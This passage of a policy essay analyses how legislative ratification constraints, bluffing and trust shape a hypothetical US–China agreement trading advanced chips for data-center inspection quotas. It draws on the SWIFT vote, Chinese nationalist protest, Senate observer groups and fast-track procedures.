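Suppose countries A and B are negotiating such a quota. Each would let the other inspect its large data centers the same number of times a year, and A would also sell B advanced chips that it now withholds. A worries more about cheating, so it wants a high number. Its executive would accept six inspections or more, and B would accept at most twelve. A's gain is the number of inspections above six, and B's is the number below twelve. If the executives split the difference, they settle on nine and each country gains three.

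Now suppose A's legislature insists on at least ten. If B believes this, the range shrinks to between ten and twelve, and splitting the difference gives eleven. A gains 5 and B gains 1, which B still prefers to no agreement. If the legislature insists on at least fourteen, there is no number both countries can accept, and each loses the 3 it would have gained.

In a third case, the legislature would have approved six inspections a year, but A's negotiator said it required ten and got eleven. Suppose the agreement runs for five years, and by renewal the legislature really does require ten. If B still trusts A, they settle on eleven again. If B has discovered the bluff, it refuses to go above nine and the agreement lapses. A has then gained two extra inspections a year for five years, but forgoes a gain of 5 a year for the next five. On average, A benefits from bluffing only if the chance of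 discovery is below 40 percent.

In a democracy the chance of exposure could easily be higher than that, because legislators explain their votes and officials write memoirs. A large majority for a quota of eleven would not prove that six would have passed, but a leading legislator might tell a reporter that she would have accepted any quota. A could also lose B's trust without bluffing. Khrushchev felt cheated over the test-ban quota, although the evidence points to a misunderstanding rather than an American lie.

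### Who could make the claim credibly

American negotiators can easily point to the Senate's two-thirds requirement, since anyone can look up the rule and the treaties that failed to meet it. But their credibility also depends on who is president. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, compared two pairs of nuclear arms agreements with Moscow. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting theirs approved, but Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama had to offer influential senators something in return, mostly military spending in areas the treaties did not cover. Obama won approval of New START by agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal. Carter came close to a similar bargain, but a series of crises made senators more suspicious of the Soviet Union, and their demands grew too large.

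Most senators cannot judge whether an adversary will comply, and they suspect a dovish president of wanting arms cuts even if the adversary would cheat. A foreign government could therefore believe a dovish president who said the Senate would insist on ten inspections. If a hawkish president said the same thing, that government might reasonably wonder whether he was describing the Senate's views or his own.

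The European Parliament showed in February 2010 that it would use its veto. The EU had agreed to let the US Treasury search data from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, for signs of terrorist financing. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called the Parliament's president the night before the vote, European Business Review reported. Members still refused consent by 378 votes to 196, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010).

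The Americans needed a deal because they had been without the data since January (The White House's *Statement by the President on the U.S.-European Union Agreement* (2010)). In July the Parliament approved a revised version by 484 votes to 109. The veto had won real changes, which Finextra's *MEPs nod through Swift data sharing deal* lists. The police agency Europol would check American requests, an EU representative in the United States would monitor the processing, and the EU would start work on its own system so that it could stop sending data in bulk. Privacy campaigners had wanted more, and EDRi's *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament* (2010) complained that members had not held to their February position on privacy.

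EU member countries can add constraints. Some agreements need ratification in every member country, and in October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, briefly stopped Belgium from signing a trade agreement with Canada. An agreement on data-center inspections might also need ratification in every member country, because it would touch on national security, which the EU's treaties leave to the member countries. With so many bodies voting, B could easily believe that one of them would refuse. For the same reason, B would probably offer less in return for a European promise.

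### Nationalist opinion as a constraint in China

A Chinese negotiator would gain little by citing the legislature. NPC Observer's *FAQs* explains that the full National People's Congress has never voted down an item on its agenda. Its Standing Committee, which ratifies treaties, has only once failed to pass a bill, an amendment to the highway law, though it has indefinitely shelved four others. The Communist Party requires the committee to seek the leadership's instructions on major issues. If a Chinese negotiator said that the Standing Committee would reject ten inspections, the other side would assume that Xi Jinping had decided to reject them.

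Chinese leaders more often point to the public. In 1987 Deng Xiaoping warned Japanese officials that if relations became more difficult, it would be "impossible to explain them to the people". *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas* (Weiss, 2013) quotes the remark and compares it to an American president's claim that Congress has tied his hands.

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that such a claim can be believable even without free elections. Protests against a foreign country are risky for the Chinese government because the crowd may turn on it, and stopping them makes it look unpatriotic. Letting protesters march is some evidence that the government will stand firm, since it has accepted that risk and made concessions harder. If it stops them instead, it has accepted political damage to keep compromise possible,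 which should reassure the other side.

The Chinese authorities allowed protests in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and on the first night a crowd nearly overran the American embassy in Beijing. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, the authorities told students to stay on campus while the two governments negotiated the release of the American crew. They do not decide whether to allow protests simply by how strongly the public feels. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014) notes that they had never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue nationalists care about most.

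Foreign governments have reasons to be skeptical. In 1999 the Chinese government bused students to the American embassy, and it has hired people to post comments online. But skepticism can be a mistake. China kept anti-Japanese protests small during the first weeks of a dispute over islands in 2010, and Weiss thinks this may have led Tokyo to expect a mild reaction when it bought some of the islands in 2012. Protests broke out in more than 200 Chinese cities, and Japan's prime minister admitted he had expected less.

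Survey experiments suggest that public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, but not rigidly. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, found that leaders might reduce public opposition to backing down, for example by accepting UN mediation or stressing the economic costs of war. A foreign negotiator who hears that the Chinese public will not allow a concession can therefore ask what the government has done to persuade the public.

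Even a believable claim may not bring a concession. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 experts in nine countries about an imaginary crisis, before and after they were told that Beijing had issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted street protests. Afterward, the experts thought China less likely to back down, but the main effect on their policy advice was to make it tougher. In a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries, those with negative feelings toward China tended to rate its resolve higher (Chubb 2026, *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*). People who are more convinced of China's resolve may therefore be less willing to make concessions.

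All of this research concerns territorial disputes and military crises. An inspection quota is a drier subject, but foreign inspectors could arouse similar feelings about sovereignty. A Chinese negotiator might also cite the military, which would want to keep foreigners away from any data center it uses. The Party controls the armed forces and keeps its discussions with them secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the generals had objected.

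### Why AI is a difficult case

In the data-center example, A's legislature has a single minimum number of inspections. A real legislature might include one group that wants many inspections because it fears cheating abroad, and another that wants few because it is protecting companies at home. Suppose a treaty needs 67 votes out of 100. Thirty-five members insist on at least ten inspections, another 35 refuse more than eight, and the other 30 would approve any number. A quota of either ten or eight gets 65 votes, and a quota of nine gets 30. The treaty therefore fails even if B agrees to ten. Under simple majority rule, both ten and eight would pass, so A's claim to need ten would be false.

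Some opponents would reject any number. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the May 2026 summit, supported talks but opposed signing any limits. It recalled that Japan left the interwar naval treaties and built without restriction, and that the Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons after signing the 1972 ban on them. It also argued that AI has no equivalent to battleship tonnage, which negotiators could count in 1922. Data centers are easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure, but an inspector inside one may still struggle to tell what its computers are being used for. B could not win these opponents over by accepting more inspections.

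Offering the chips would add another group of opponents. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that members of Congress are seeking tough new limits on sales to China. They also quote an analyst who calls Chinese access to leading American models "politically radioactive" in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep both chip sales and model access out of the safety talks. If negotiators took that advice, A would have to find something else to offer B.

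Companies would act as informal ratifiers, because they own most of the buildings that house the systems and employ most of the people who understand them. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an undergraduate prize essay from China Focus, estimates that about two dozen organizations in the two countries work at the frontier. The figure is rough, but if it is close, each company's cooperation matters a great deal. American companies sometimes refuse governments. Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to the company's Mythos model, and the company has clashed with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models.

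An American negotiator could say that AI companies would fight a plan to let foreign inspectors examine their models. The other side could answer that Congress can pass a law requiring the companies to accept inspections, as it did with chemical plants. The claim that companies would resist would be weaker coming from China, where leading AI companies have closer ties to the state.

Technical terms may also go out of date before a legislature votes. Suppose the agreement defines a large data center as one that uses at least 100 megawatts, and the vote comes two years after signing. If chips do twice as much work per watt by then, a 50-megawatt site can do what a 100-megawatt site did when negotiators chose the threshold, but inspectors would have no right to enter it. The treaty could let a technical committee revise the threshold, but legislators would then be voting on a rule that others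 could change. Congress wrote its own thresholds into law for the chemical weapons treaty, and American officials still had to follow them decades later.

The harm from having no agreement can change just as quickly. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point in the effort to restart US–China talks. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the restriction on Fable.

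A legislature's minimum could shift with such events. A's legislators might sincerely insist on ten inspections in January, then accept six in June after a frightening accident. If A's companies pulled further ahead, the legislators might instead see less need for a deal and ask for fourteen. B would have trouble telling a changed minimum from a false one, so a negotiator who accurately reported a minimum of ten in January could look like a liar by summer.

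### How citing the legislature can damage trust

Citing the legislature can do damage even if B doesn't suspect a lie, because it can make B doubt that the chips will arrive. In the example, the chips are worth up to twelve inspections to B. Suppose B has to open its data centers whether or not A's legislature lets the chip sales go ahead. If B thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the chips will arrive, it will accept at most nine inspections. To accept eleven, B needs to be about 92 percent sure.

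A's complaints can therefore backfire. If they convince B that the legislature requires ten inspections but is hard to predict, B's maximum may drop below ten. This happens once B puts the chance of receiving the chips below about 83 percent. B also has to consider that, after approval, the legislature could narrow inspectors' access to A's own sites, as Congress did with the chemical weapons treaty.

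B's natural response is to ask A to deliver the chips before any inspections take place. That moves the risk to A, which might deliver the chips and then be refused the inspections. By its own reckoning, A can bear this risk better than B can, because it won the better terms and has more to gain. If A gives up the equivalent of six inspections and is entitled to eleven, it can expect to come out ahead as long as it thinks B is at least 55 percent likely to keep its word. But the legislators who demanded ten inspections because they distrust B are unlikely to vote for delivering the chips first.

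B can also claim a constraint of its own. If A says that its legislature needs ten and B says that its public will allow no more than nine, the talks fail, even if A would accept as little as six and B would concede as much as twelve. After the SWIFT vote in 2010, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file said that if the American government asked Congress to hand all Americans' bank data to a foreign power, "we know what they would say". She defended her own legislature by citing the other side's, and the reply was effective because the Americans could hardly deny it.

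If the executive publicly claims to need ten inspections, domestic opponents learn what to demand. Legislators who might have accepted eight have now heard the executive call ten the minimum, and they would look weak if they settled for less. The claim also makes clear whose votes matter. Kreps and colleagues show that a specialist whose endorsement can sway other legislators can demand something in return for it. That concession may hurt the foreign partner too. If A's legislature approves the quota in return for a new military AI program, B gets the inspection agreement but faces a better-armed rival.

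### The case for an honest warning

A negotiator still has good reason to warn the other side about a legislature that really will refuse. If A signs at nine knowing that only ten can pass, B may prepare its sites and defend the deal at home before A's legislature rejects it. B would have more reason to resent that silence than a warning it disliked. The Turkish parliament's vote in 2003 similarly left American troops waiting offshore.

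An honest warning and a bluff can use the same words. A negotiator can make them somewhat easier to tell apart by taking less than the warning could win. If A says that its legislature needs ten inspections and then accepts ten, giving up one more that it could have won, A gains 4 instead of 5 and B gains 2 instead of 1. The agreement can also survive more doubt, because B needs to be only 83 percent sure of receiving the chips, rather than 92 percent.

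A negotiator is also more credible if she mentions the legislature when doing so hurts her own side. An American who says that the Senate wants more inspections, and adds that Congress might block the chip sales, gives her counterpart information that lowers the value of her offer. A bluffer would have less reason to admit that the sales might be blocked. Obama's negotiators could have told Iran more about how fragile sanctions relief was, though Iran might have conceded less in return.

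B will discount a promise that A honestly warns is uncertain, however politely A words the warning. But the warning lets B discount the promise by roughly the right amount. Without it, B would discover the problem after the vote and then discount everything A says.

### Legislators as observers

Bringing legislators into the talks can make it easier to check a negotiator's warning that the legislature will reject a deal. In 1985 the Senate's leaders, Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, created the Arms Control Observer Group with President Ronald Reagan's support. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, the group had twelve senators from both parties. They could join American delegations, advise the negotiators in private and meet Soviet delegates informally. Dole and Byrd wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous decade, when three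 arms agreements with Moscow had failed to win enough support in the Senate.

The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, with all of the group's original members in favor, and the START treaty in 1992 by 93 to 6. The group probably deserves only some of the credit, because both parties favored arms control in those years. An American participant wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the negotiators kept a core group of senators involved throughout, but wider interest in Congress grew only near the end.

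Its successor, the National Security Working Group, did worse when Obama negotiated New START in 2009 and 2010. Only two senators traveled to observe the talks. Jon Kyl, the leading Republican on the treaty, used the meetings to look for its weaknesses. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, four of them members of the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) attributes the weaker result to haste and the choice of senators, and argues that members of the original group felt negotiators took their concerns seriously. During the New START debate, the Carnegie Endowment had urged the Senate to revive the original group.

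The Observer Group also followed the chemical weapons talks, but the Senate still attached 28 conditions to the resulting treaty. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, was not among the group's first members. Observers can report what they themselves would accept, but a later election may give the decisive votes to someone else.

Observers would strengthen a true claim by A's negotiator and make a false one riskier, because B's delegates could ask them informally about ten inspections. The observers might exaggerate, as Kibris's model predicts, but B could compare what several of them said in private. A hawkish observer would be especially useful after the signing. Kreps and colleagues find that a hawk's endorsement can persuade other legislators even if they know that the president gave something in return, because a sufficiently hawkish senator would not back a dangerous deal whatever the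 president offered.

### Guaranteed votes and early approval

In 1974 Congress introduced a guaranteed vote on trade agreements, known as fast track, which addresses the fear that a legislature will rewrite the text. Under a similar procedure, A's legislature could reject a quota of eleven but could not change it to thirteen. Fast track has a long record in trade, but its protection has some gaps. President George H. W. Bush signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1992, but Bill Clinton added side agreements on labor and the environment before Congress voted. The House then approved NAFTA by 234 to 200. In April 2008 the House suspended the timetable for a trade agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not approve that agreement until October 2011.

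Fast track protects a text from amendment, but a new president can still ask for more, and a chamber can change its own rules. Fast track also usually replaces the Senate's two-thirds requirement with a simple majority in each house. That would let the quota pass in the divided legislature, where eight and ten inspections each fall two votes short of 67, but A could no longer say that only ten would pass.

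Asking the legislature to approve terms before the executive signs would give B more certainty. During the SWIFT debate, members of the European Parliament were angry that they had seen the first deal only after governments had made it, and one said their consent should not be "a retrospective tool" (Out-Law News). The later version passed easily after members helped obtain changes. Congress set its conditions for nuclear trade with India before the two governments finished their agreement, and later approved the result.

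In the data-center example, a law approving the chip sales along with any quota of ten or more could give B the 92 percent confidence it needs to accept eleven. The law would also be stronger evidence than anything legislators said in hearings, because it would bind them until they passed another. The executive would take a risk in asking for such a law, because the vote might reveal to B that legislators were content with six, and the negotiator would then lose her argument. A law passed early might also fix a definition of a large data center that no longer made sense when the agreement took effect.

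### Private vote counts and reversible steps

A could instead show B its vote count in confidence. Suppose the count lists 70 members who would support ten inspections and only 58 who would support nine. B would learn that the tenth inspection mattered and could have its embassy check some of the names. The nearest precedent is Carter's decision to send Senator Byrd to Bonn in 1978 to explain what Congress would accept on oil prices. It seems to have worked, but successful private disclosures leave few records, so nobody can say how often private disclosure fails.

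Vote counts can be wrong, as Senate Democrats discovered with the test ban in 1999. They can also leak, and a legislator who reads in a newspaper that the executive promised her vote to a foreign government may change how she votes. If B is China, it has no comparable count to offer in return.

The remaining remedy is to reduce what each side can lose if the other fails to deliver. A could release the chips in quarterly batches, and B could allow a quarter of the year's inspections after each batch. At eleven inspections a year, if B had to go first and A broke its promise, B would lose at most about three inspections instead of eleven. The revised SWIFT agreement offered a slower form of this protection by letting the EU end the agreement after five years if it had not built its own system for extracting the data (European Parliament).

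Reversible steps have a mixed record with Iran. Temporary waivers let Obama offer sanctions relief that Congress would not have made permanent, but they made it easy for Trump to take the relief away. Some steps on AI could not be reversed, because A cannot get back chips it has delivered and B cannot erase what inspectors have learned.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, goes further and proposes that each country act for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two governments would exchange information about testing and safeguards, and treat binding agreements as a bonus. Most of this would not need a legislature's approval, so the governments could not use the need for approval as leverage, and would not risk losing the agreement in a vote. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough as the technology develops. It would not,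 for example, give either country a right to inspect the other's data centers.
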